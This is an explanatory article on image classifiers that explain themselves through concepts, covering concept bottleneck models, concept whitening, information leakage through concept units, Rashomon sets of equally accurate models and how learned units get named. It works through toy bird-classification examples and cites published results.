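# Image classifiers built to explain themselves by concepts, and how the concepts they learn are named

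## Units, concepts and explanations built in during training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird. Modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training. A person cannot tell from those numbers why a given picture got a given answer. Some researchers therefore build the explanation into the classifier. Its decision has to pass through a small set of internal components, each of which should detect one concept, such as a crest or a barred wing. A concept here is any property that applies to some images or image regions and not to others, whether or not people have a word for it.

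People choose the concepts before training in some of these systems, while in others the network learns its own concepts during training. People then work out what each learned component detects, usually by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, and give it a short name. It is an open question how much to trust these names, because they are based on what someone noticed in a few images, and the classifier may rely on something else in them.

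### From pixels to a class score

A digital photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which successive layers of units transform. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image, and a high activation means a strong response. In convolutional networks, which are designed for images, a unit called a filter applies the same weights to each small region of its input, giving one activation per region. The word "unit" covers filters, single neurons and single coordinates of a layer's output.

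During training, the network classifies images that people have already labelled, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. After many rounds, early units tend to respond to edges and some deeper ones to things like wheels or grass. The algorithm adjusts the weights only to reduce the error, not to make units match human ideas.

The final step, from units to classes, is often just one more weighted sum. Imagine a toy classifier that only has to tell blue jays from eastern bluebirds, with three units just before the output. A photograph of a blue jay produces these numbers:

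| Unit | Activation | Weight for "blue jay" | Weight for "bluebird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 0.9 | 2 | −2 |
| Barred wing | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Orange breast | 0.1 | −1 | 3 |

The score for "blue jay" is 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.5. The score for "bluebird" is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.5. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, and a gap of 4.0 gives "blue jay" about 98%. The sum also explains the score, because it shows that the crest unit supplied 1.8 of the 2.5 points. This explanation is good only if "crest" is the right name for the unit. The name is given in this example, but a real network produces only a column of unlabelled numbers.

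### Explaining a model during training or after it

*Ante-hoc* explanations come from a structure that designers build into a model and train with it, as in the toy classifier. *Post-hoc* explanations are computed for a finished model that was not designed to give any. According to a review cited in *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria* (2025), every taxonomy of explainable AI makes this distinction. A typical post-hoc tool is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence a class's score. Another is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original model.

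The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that such explanations "must be wrong". One reason she gives is that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original superfluous. Any separate explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the user does not know where. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in one case out of ten.

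Even an imitation that gives nearly the same answers as the original model can reach them for different reasons. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions quite well while giving defendants a false account of how the model made them. Saliency maps leave out most of what one wants to know, because they show where the evidence lies but not what the network does with it. Rudin shows that on one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

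The logical part of this argument applies most strongly to imitations. It applies less to post-hoc work that inspects the network's own parts. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, for example, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) name the units of a trained classifier and stress that they interpret its internal computation directly. But even with such methods there is a practical difficulty. If an explanation of a bird classifier points to the branch instead of the bird, the explanation method may have failed, or the classifier may really rely on branches. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, give this ambiguity as their reason for training a model to predict and explain at the same time.

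### Where the names come from

"Ante-hoc" describes how a model is built, and the words in its explanations may still be chosen after training. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes ante-hoc methods as ones that build the mapping from internal representations to human-understandable concepts into training. This fits concept bottleneck models, in which people label the concepts in advance and every unit has a name before training begins. It fits much less well when Sarkar and colleagues train their classifier without any concept labels, because training fixes what each unit computes and a person has to work out afterwards what the unit detects.

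In the bird example, replacing the name "crest" with "tail" would not change any number in the table. A name added later is therefore a post-hoc explanation of one part of an ante-hoc model, and Rudin's worry applies to it too. The name may match the unit on the pictures somebody checked and still fail to describe what the unit computes.

Naming usually follows a routine of three steps:

1. Researchers train a network that contains concept units.
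2. They run a collection of images, the probe set, through the finished network and pick out, for each unit, the images with the highest activations. These are the unit's top-activating images.
3. They give the unit a name for whatever those images seem to have in common.

*Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformer networks, also separates discovering concepts from naming them, although it works on models that are already trained. A concept model first learns a set of dimensions from the network's activations, and human-meaningful labels are assigned later.

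The probe set determines which concepts anyone can extract, as Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) note in *DUNE*. If the probe set contains no owls, no unit will be named "owl", whatever it responds to. A common probe set is ImageNet-1k, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Top-activating images can show that a crest is present whenever a unit is strongly active, but not that the unit is active whenever a crest is present. A unit whose top sixteen images are all crested jays might not activate for a cockatoo. Bağcı and colleagues therefore measure the two directions with separate scores.

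Sometimes the top images have nothing in common. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such units that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Newer networks have such units too, and Bağcı and colleagues illustrate their method with one that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attributes the phenomenon to limits on how much a network can represent and to "superposition", in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by letting the concepts overlap. A single short name for such a unit is bound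 to be misleading, and a person who looks at only four or five top images may not notice that the unit responds to unrelated things.

The person can also leave the naming to a vision-language model, which places images and texts in one space so that a program can measure how similar they are. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together, one to turn an image into a list of numbers and the other to turn a text into a list of the same length. The program scales both lists to length one, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The networks were trained on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts.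 In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the similarity of the matching pairs and lowered that of the roughly one billion mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with the names of the classes and picks the closest. On ImageNet this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, though CLIP had used none of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

When CLIP is used to name units, the texts are candidate words from a list called the vocabulary, and each unit gets the word that best fits the images it responds to. The unit gets a word even if none of them fits. CLIP was also trained to score fit using text that people write next to pictures. Radford and colleagues gathered these pairs with 500,000 search queries, starting from the words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. A visual property that nobody writes about is unlikely to appear in such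 data.

### When a unit represents a concept

It helps to have a standard that a name could fail. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes one with two conditions. A part of a model represents a concept if

- the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and
- removing or changing the part removes or changes what the concept does in the prediction (functional role).

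The functional condition rests on the view that having a concept shows in what one can do with it. A child who has learned addition, for example, can solve sums she has never seen. Barez and colleagues set a similar requirement for a neuron that supposedly represents "blue", and add that its activation should stay close to zero when nothing blue is present. Both conditions can hold by degrees, and Freiesleben expects perfect representation to be the exception.

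The bird example shows that a unit can meet one of the two conditions without the other. The crest unit in the classifier above clearly has a functional role. Setting it to zero lowers the score for "blue jay" from 2.5 to 0.7 and raises the score for "bluebird" from −1.5 to 0.3. The gap between the scores shrinks from 4.0 to 0.4, and the probability of "blue jay" drops from 98% to about 60%.

Suppose a second classifier has the same three units and the same activations, but its crest unit has a weight of 1 for both classes. The scores are 1.6 and 1.2, and the answer is still "blue jay", with a probability of about 60%. Setting the crest unit to zero lowers the scores to 0.7 and 0.3, but the gap between them is still 0.4, so the probability does not change. This unit responds to crests as well as the one in the first classifier does. It has the same top-activating images and would get the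 same name, but "because it has a crest" is a false explanation of the second classifier's decision.

Removing a unit can also have little effect because another unit detects the same concept. Bau and colleagues found several units for "airplane" and several for "head" in a single layer. In such cases, the concept may matter a good deal to the prediction even though no single unit is essential.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what happens in real networks. Bau and colleagues took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and set the output of chosen units in a 512-unit layer to zero, without retraining. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. With those four zeroed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. With the top twenty zeroed, it fell to 53.5%,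 while accuracy over all scenes barely changed (53.3% before, 52.6% after).

Freiesleben is unconvinced by such evidence, and points out that removing units that look meaningful often does little to a network's performance. In the removal experiments he discusses, accuracy on single classes dropped by around 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports a similar pattern but interprets it more favourably. It finds that removing one unit seldom changes overall accuracy much but significantly lowers accuracy on some classes.

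Some of this disagreement is about whether to remove one unit or twenty, and whether to measure the effect on all classes or only on the worst-hit one. The ski-resort result is good evidence that small groups of units matter to particular classes, but weaker evidence that the units' names are accurate. Removing a "snow" unit that also responded to white walls and overcast skies could cause the same drop, and the experiment would not distinguish it from a unit that responded only to snow.

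Classifiers with built-in explanations have an advantage here, at least where the decision is a short weighted sum over the concept units, because anyone can read a unit's functional role off the weights, as with the birds. Checking coactivation still requires images that contain the concept and images that don't, and someone has to judge which are which. Freiesleben stresses the added risk that people tend to find the concepts they already have.

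## Concept bottleneck models: units given names before training

Names added after training can be hard to trust. An alternative is to choose the names first and train each unit to fit its name. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They had in mind users such as a radiologist who grades arthritis in knee X-rays with the help of a network. She may want to know whether a bone spur contributed to the grade, and what the grade would be if the apparent spur were only a flaw in the image. An ordinary network has no single number representing the spur that she could change to find out.

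### Two stages, trained in three ways

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The concept stage, g, turns the image x into a short list of numbers, one for each concept. The class stage, f, turns that list into the prediction ŷ. The image can affect the prediction only through the list, which is why it is called a "bottleneck". To build such a model, Koh and colleagues took a standard network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for differences between each unit's value and the human label for its concept. Only the training images need human concept labels.

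For birds, Koh and colleagues used CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. One crowdworker per photograph had marked which of 312 attributes it showed, such as a wing colour or a beak shape. These labels were noisy, partly because one worker might call a belly red and another call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", every crow photograph received that label, whether or not a wing was visible. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. For knees, they used 36,369 X-rays. Radiologists had graded ten features in each, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model had to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3.

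Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages. Here, c stands for the true concept labels, y for the true class, L_C for the error in the concept values and L_Y for the error in the final prediction.

- *Independent* training minimises L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, L_Y(f(c), y). The class stage learns only from true concept labels.
- *Sequential* training fits the concept stage in the same way and then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The class stage learns from predicted concepts, mistakes included.
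- *Joint* training adjusts both stages at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much the concepts count, and as it approaches zero the model turns into an ordinary network.

The table gives their errors on images held back from training. The X-ray error is a root mean square, roughly the typical distance from the true grade.

| Training | Wrong species | X-ray grade error | Wrong bird concepts |
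|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 | 9.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its 9.3% concept error comes from small classifiers that Koh and colleagues trained afterwards to find the same concepts in its activations. These classifiers made almost three times as many mistakes as the bottleneck models' concept units, which is a good reason to name the concepts before training when one knows which ones matter.

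Bottleneck models were also more accurate than an ordinary network when backgrounds became misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, and the bottleneck models' was 48% to 50%. The researchers argue that the bottleneck models did better because many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training. An error rate near one half still suggests that a lot of background information passed through the bottleneck.

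### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck lets a person intervene by overwriting a concept value, and the class stage then recomputes the answer. In an invented example, a photograph shows an American goldfinch, a yellow bird with black wings. The wings are in glaring sunlight, and the concept stage gets their colour wrong.

| Unit | Predicted value | Corrected value | Weight for "goldfinch" | Weight for "yellow warbler" |
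|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Black wing | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Yellow wing | 0.8 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

With the predicted values, "goldfinch" scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.1 and "yellow warbler" scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 2 = 2.1. The gap of 2.2 gives "yellow warbler" a probability of about 90%. A birdwatcher, who need not know the species, then says that the wing is black, which changes the two wing units from 0.2 and 0.8 to 1 and 0. The scores become 3.9 and −1.1, and the answer changes to "goldfinch" with a probability of over 99%.

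Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the dataset's labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, such as those for wing colour and beak shape. The researchers call the bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that the expert makes no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

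How much corrections helped depended on the training method. Independent models did best once all concepts were corrected, since their class stage had learned from true concept labels. In the jointly trained bird model, the class stage received raw scores, which have no fixed value for "yes" or "no", so Koh and colleagues had to choose a typical high or low score as the correction. A version that used probabilities instead responded better to corrections but made more errors without them (22.4% against 19.9%).

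### Concept whitening: named axes in a layer that stays open

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) also choose concepts in advance, but they do not require the network to base its decision on those concepts alone. They change one layer of the network so that a few of its axes (coordinates of its output) line up with the chosen concepts.

In an ordinary layer, activations are correlated, and the directions for two unrelated concepts can nearly coincide. Whitening removes the correlation by subtracting the average activation μ from each activation vector z and multiplying by a matrix W, chosen so that every coordinate has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated. Any rotation of the result still has these properties, so the designers can choose a useful one. Chen and colleagues search for the rotation Q that gives pictures of airplanes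 the highest possible average on one axis, pictures of beds the highest average on another, and so on. The layer's output is then QᵀW(z − μ). They train the classifier as usual and update the rotation after every twentieth batch.

The concept pictures can come from another dataset. Chen and colleagues cropped labelled objects out of everyday photographs and used them in networks that classify scenes. One extra pass over the training data was enough, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in all four networks they tried. Concepts also became easier to separate, as the similarity between pictures of different concepts, relative to that between pictures of the same concept, fell from 0.94 to 0.35.

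The method does not give a complete account of a decision. Later layers also use the unnamed axes, so the named values do not add up to the answer, unlike in a bottleneck that ends in a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues instead estimate an axis's importance by shuffling its values among images and measuring how much the error grows.

Their results also show that a name chosen in advance can be wrong. In the sixteenth layer of an 18-layer network, the top-activating images on each axis showed the concept it was named for. But in the second layer, the top images on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and those on the "bed" axis had warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed". Two layers cannot recognise an airplane, so the axis came to represent the nearest thing they could detect. Chen and colleagues reasonably treat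 this as a discovery about what early layers can represent, but a user who trusted the axis's label would be misled.

### How a concept value can carry the class

Koh and colleagues found that, in a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. This should not happen if the class stage uses each unit for the concept it is named after. The usual explanation is leakage, meaning that concept units carry information about the class beyond what their names cover.

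Blue jays and northern cardinals both have crests. Suppose a joint model has to tell them apart with a single unit, "crest".

1. The correct label is 1 for every bird of both species. Accuracy scores usually count any value above 0.5 as "present", so 0.73 and 0.95 are both correct.
2. Training also rewards getting the species right. If the unit's value is 0.73 for jays and 0.95 for cardinals, the concept penalty is a little higher than it could be, but the two species now have different values.
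3. The class stage can exploit the difference. It might multiply the value by 50, subtract 42 and answer "cardinal" if the result is positive. A jay gets −5.5 and a cardinal 5.5, so each answer has a probability above 99%.

Concept accuracy and species accuracy are both perfect here, but the explanation "cardinal, because it has a crest" is false. A unit that could only output 0 or 1 would output 1 for every bird, so no rule could recover the species from it.

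If a user sees a jay's crest and sets the unit to 1 to confirm it, the result is 50 × 1 − 42 = 8, and the model's answer, which was right, changes to "cardinal". A value of 0.73 may come from leakage or from a blurred photograph, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

Evidence that real models do this came within a year. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the X-ray models with only one concept at a time. A predictor given the radiologists' true value for that concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, although they had only a predicted version of it. Their single unit must have carried more information about the grade than the concept itself does. Independent models showed no such advantage overall, with errors from 0.58 to 0.79.

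Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts and found that "wing pattern" depended on pixels all over the bird, in independent models as well as joint ones. The maps are weaker evidence, and they suspect saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested concepts that were useless for the task. Models had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the images contained no fours or fives. Graded concept values still predicted the answer better than yes-or-no values did. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that concept whitening does not fully prevent leakage, because a single axis can still encode several concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test on artificial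 data whose concepts carry no information about the class. Accuracy was high with graded values but about 50%, the level of guessing, with yes-or-no values.

Havasi and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022, summarised in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). They kept yes-or-no concepts, predicted them one after another so that each could depend on the earlier ones, and added a separate "side channel" for whatever else the class stage needed. This makes the extra information explicit, but the class stage may then rely on the side channel. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that the method improves accuracy but weakens both interpretation and intervention.

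### Measuring leakage and finding its causes

Accuracy scores cannot detect leakage, as the jays and cardinals show. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore define two scores based on information theory. The central quantity is the mutual information I(a, b), the amount by which knowing a reduces one's uncertainty about b. If H(y) is the uncertainty about the class at the outset, the *concepts-task leakage* of a unit with value ĉ and true label c is

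max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

The score is the share of the uncertainty about the class that the unit's value removes, minus the share that the true concept label removes. With equal numbers of jays and cardinals, H(y) is one bit. The true label "crest" is the same for every bird, so it removes none of the uncertainty, while the leaky value identifies the species and removes the whole bit. The score is therefore 1, the maximum. *Interconcept leakage* applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. It is high if, for example, the crest unit's value predicts the wing unit's value better than the true crest label predicts the true wing label.

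Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on computer-generated pictures of simple solid shapes. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the experimenters replaced all predicted concepts with the true ones, one model remained as accurate as before, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of the accuracy that the true concepts allow. Unlike the original accuracy scores, the leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy shortfall with true concepts ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, with 0.72 for the birds. The leakage score therefore helps predict the shortfall, but far from perfectly.

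Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes:

- **Too little weight on the concepts.** Leakage falls as λ rises, but it levels off above zero, and with a very large λ the model may fail to learn the task.
- **Values with too much room.** Raw scores leak more than probabilities when the true labels are only yes or no.
- **Missing concepts.** When the experimenters removed some of the concepts a task needs, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.
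- **A class stage that is too simple.** A weighted sum cannot express every relation between concepts and classes, and training makes up for it by distorting the concept values. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause involves a trade-off, because the weighted sum makes a unit's role in the final step easy to read but can make the unit itself harder to interpret.

One example of missing concepts is a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the listed concepts do not cover. During training, the model can learn to encode that information in its value for "tumour grade". If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

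Some newer designs, such as concept embedding models, have even more room for leakage because they represent each concept with a vector of numbers instead of one value. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts from training left such a model's species accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that its accuracy did not depend mainly on the named concepts. These models can also respond well to corrections while leaking heavily. Their training includes simulated corrections, and the vector that a correct value selects can end up with extra information about the class. A successful correction is therefore weaker evidence that a concept's name is accurate than it first appears.

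Based on these causes, they advise designers to train several classifiers on the true concept labels alone before building a model. If even the most flexible classifier does poorly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and the task does not suit a concept-based model unless more labels are added. Otherwise, they recommend choosing concept values that carry no more information than the labels and using the leakage scores to set λ.

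### Yes-or-no concepts and what they cost

The simplest response to leakage is to give the class stage only ones and zeros. Parisini and colleagues treat models with yes-or-no concepts and independently trained stages as free of leakage by construction, and both of their leakage scores stay near zero for these models.

Restricting concepts to yes or no removes the hidden information that graded values can carry, but it also discards real uncertainty. In Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), switching from graded to yes-or-no concepts lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on the birds, and from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs of everyday objects and animals. Park's own model uses yes-or-no concepts and more than recovers these modest losses, reaching 72.4% on the birds. It learns typical combinations of concepts, such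 as black wings with a black body. When a user corrects one concept, the combinations that fit the correction gain weight and the other concepts shift accordingly, whereas a standard bottleneck leaves them unchanged.

Training a unit on binary concept labels does not guarantee that it detects what its name describes. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point to the majority vote, which gave all photographs of a species the same 112 labels and each species its own pattern of labels. A network can recognise the species by any means and output the matching pattern. Its concept accuracy would then be 100%, even on labels for wings that are out of the picture.

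Saralajew and colleagues went back to the original labels, which describe individual photographs and agree with the species-wide labels in only about 82% of cases. A model with a concept accuracy of 95% or more must therefore be predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible. When they trained classifiers on the labels for each photograph, they got a species accuracy of at most 37.5%, while bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. Some of this large gap may come from flaws in the labels, since a single crowdworker labelled each photograph, often carelessly, and a yes or no can't record how strongly an image shows a concept.

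The audit also undercuts the advice to test the labels first, at least on this dataset. Parisini and colleagues tested the species-wide labels, found that a classifier could identify the species from them with 100% accuracy, and took the concept list to be nearly complete. But arbitrary codes, unique to each species, would also give 100% accuracy.

To find out where the extra accuracy comes from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted the concept stage to small patches of the image. The accuracy of predicting species from the concept values dropped from 72% to 43%, close to what the true labels support. Most of the extra accuracy had therefore come from evidence spread over the image. But even the restricted models often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail, so a unit named "wing" could actually be detecting the head.

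Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concepts are incomplete, a model may need some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction. Saralajew and colleagues summarise this argument and largely accept it. It is reasonable if the goal is accuracy under human supervision, but it does not help someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer.

### Equally accurate models that use different concepts

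Even if a bottleneck model had no leakage and perfectly named units, its explanation would describe only that model. Other models might do the task equally well in other ways. Statisticians call the set of all models that perform about equally well a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such sets among bottleneck models. They trained ten models at once on top of a shared network and penalized them for producing similar concept values on the same image. They counted a model as equally good if its combined error on classes and concepts was at most 0.03 above that of the best conventionally trained model, which is roughly 1.5 percentage points on each.

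One of the datasets Feng and colleagues used has 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. Five of the ten models recognised beavers correctly, each with a different main justification. One relied mostly on what beavers lack, such as stripes and flight. Another gave weight to their chewing teeth and small size. A third relied by far the most on the absence of hands, and also used "jungle", which Feng and colleagues classify as spurious. Across all ten models, the ten most important concepts from each included 59 different concepts.

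The disagreement arose partly because Feng and colleagues trained their models for variety. But even ten models that differed only in their random starting weights had, between them, 43 different concepts in their top tens on the animals and 51 on the birds, where complete agreement would have given 10. Ordinary training therefore produces one of many possible explanations, partly by chance.

The explanation "It is a beaver because of its chewing teeth" may therefore correctly describe one model's computation. But chewing teeth may not be what distinguishes beavers in the data, and another equally accurate model might not use them. To show that a concept matters to the task itself, researchers would have to check whether it stays important across many good models.

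On a set of celebrity portraits, ten such models had comparable accuracy, but a standard measure of unequal treatment between groups ranged from 0.001 to 0.059. Feng and colleagues see this as an opportunity because a user can pick the fairest model without losing accuracy. They also acknowledge the danger of cherry-picking. A company could choose the model with the most presentable explanation, and that explanation might be entirely true. They suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or publishing the whole set alongside the chosen model.

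## Classifiers that learn concepts without labels: the Sarkar framework and BotCL

Choosing and labelling concepts in advance takes a lot of work, and it works only when somebody knows which concepts matter. Other networks learn their concepts without labels. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the first fully unsupervised system with built-in explanations was the self-explaining neural network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018).

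A self-explaining neural network computes the score for a class as

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the value of concept i in image x and θᵢ(x) is that concept's weight. This is the weighted sum from the blue jay example with one change: the weights come from a second network and depend on the image. A crest might count for 2 points in one photograph and 0.5 in another. This flexibility creates a loophole. The model could give every concept the value 1 in every image and do all the recognising through the weights, and the output would still look like a list of concepts with their contributions.

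To close the loophole, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise weights that change quickly from one image to a similar one. The penalty is

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

The first term is how the score changes when the pixels change slightly. The second is how it would change if only the concept values changed and the weights stayed fixed. If the concept values were always 1, the second term would be zero, and the penalty would be large wherever the score responded to the image.

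They also set three requirements for the concepts. The concept values should preserve the relevant information in the image, a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe it, and people should understand each concept immediately. They built the first two requirements into the training. For the third, which they call "more subjective", they had no training term and displayed the images that activated each concept most strongly. On handwritten digits, the images for one concept shared a diagonal stroke common in sevens. On CIFAR-10, the concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. When the model mistook a deer for a ship, the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

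### A concept branch beside an ordinary classifier

The second network makes self-explaining networks large and slow to train. Sarkar and colleagues dropped it and attached the concepts to a standard classifier instead, which cut training time and memory to about 60%. Their model processes an image in four steps:

1. A standard network, ResNet18, turns the image into a list of features, and its last layer predicts a class from them. This is the base classifier.
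2. A single added layer, the concept encoder, turns the same features into a short list of concept values (10 for CIFAR-10, 100 for ImageNet).
3. A second classifier, also a single layer, predicts the class from the concept values alone.
4. A decoder tries to redraw the image from the concept values.

Let y be the true class, ỹ the base classifier's prediction, ỹ_c the prediction from the concepts, x the image and x̂ the redrawn image. Training minimises

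L_C(y, ỹ) + α L_R(x, x̂) + β L_F(ỹ, ỹ_c)

The classification loss L_C trains the base classifier to predict the correct class. The reconstruction loss L_R is the squared difference between the two images, and it encourages the concept values to encode the image's appearance as well as its class. The fidelity loss L_F penalises disagreement between the two classifiers, so that the concepts account for the base classifier's predictions. Sarkar and colleagues set α to 0.0001 and β to 0.1.

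Two further terms are optional. If people have labelled the concepts, one term can penalise concept values that differ from their labels, much as in a concept bottleneck model. If not, the model can learn from a task that needs no labels, which is to predict from the concept values whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Adding the rotation task slightly improved predictions from the concepts on all four datasets and slightly lowered the base classifier's accuracy.

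The table gives results obtained without concept labels. AwA2 is a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The last column is for a test described below.

| Dataset | Self-explaining network | Base classifier | Concepts alone | Agreement of the two classifiers | Concepts alone, high values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 91.7% | 90.9% | 99.1% | 43.2% |
| ImageNet | 58.6% | 65.1% | 59.7% | 90.2% | 34.5% |
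| AwA2 | 76.4% | 81.0% | 79.3% | 97.8% | 37.6% |
| Birds | 58.8% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 97.5% | 34.4% |

The model's final prediction comes from the base classifier, which does not receive the concept values. Sarkar and colleagues chose this design to keep accuracy high. The concepts are therefore not a bottleneck, and the concept classifier is an imitation of the base classifier in Rudin's sense, although the two share features and train together. On ImageNet, the two classifiers predict different classes for about one image in ten.

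The separation also affects comparisons with other systems. A concept bottleneck model's answer has to pass through its concepts, so its 64.2% accuracy on the birds is best compared with the 62.6% reached from Sarkar and colleagues' concepts. Their base classifier, with concept labels and the same kind of network, reached 65.3%, but its answer does not have to pass through the concepts.

### Switching concepts off

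Sarkar and colleagues propose an intervention to test whether strong concepts are essential to a classifier's predictions. They scale the concept values to lie between 0 and 1, set every value above a threshold to zero, and predict the class again. A large drop in accuracy indicates that the strong concepts were essential. On CIFAR-10, their system's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 43.2%, whereas the self-explaining network still reached 66.6% under the same test. Their system also had the largest drop on the other datasets.

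The test shows that the concept classifier relies on the high values. It shows less about the model's actual decision, because the base classifier makes that decision and changing the concept values doesn't affect it. The remaining accuracy is above chance (10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet), so the values below the threshold still carry a lot of information about the class, but top-activating images don't show what these low values mean.

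### What the units turned out to be

Sarkar and colleagues also interpreted each unit by looking at the images that activated it most. On ImageNet, one unit's images showed tigers, cheetahs and other cats, and the researchers describe the concept as the faces of such animals. The same images might equally suggest patterned fur, and they are not enough to determine which concept the unit detects. On CIFAR-10, each unit's images came mostly from a single class, so an explanation amounts to "it is a cat because the cat unit is active", which adds little to the classifier's answer.

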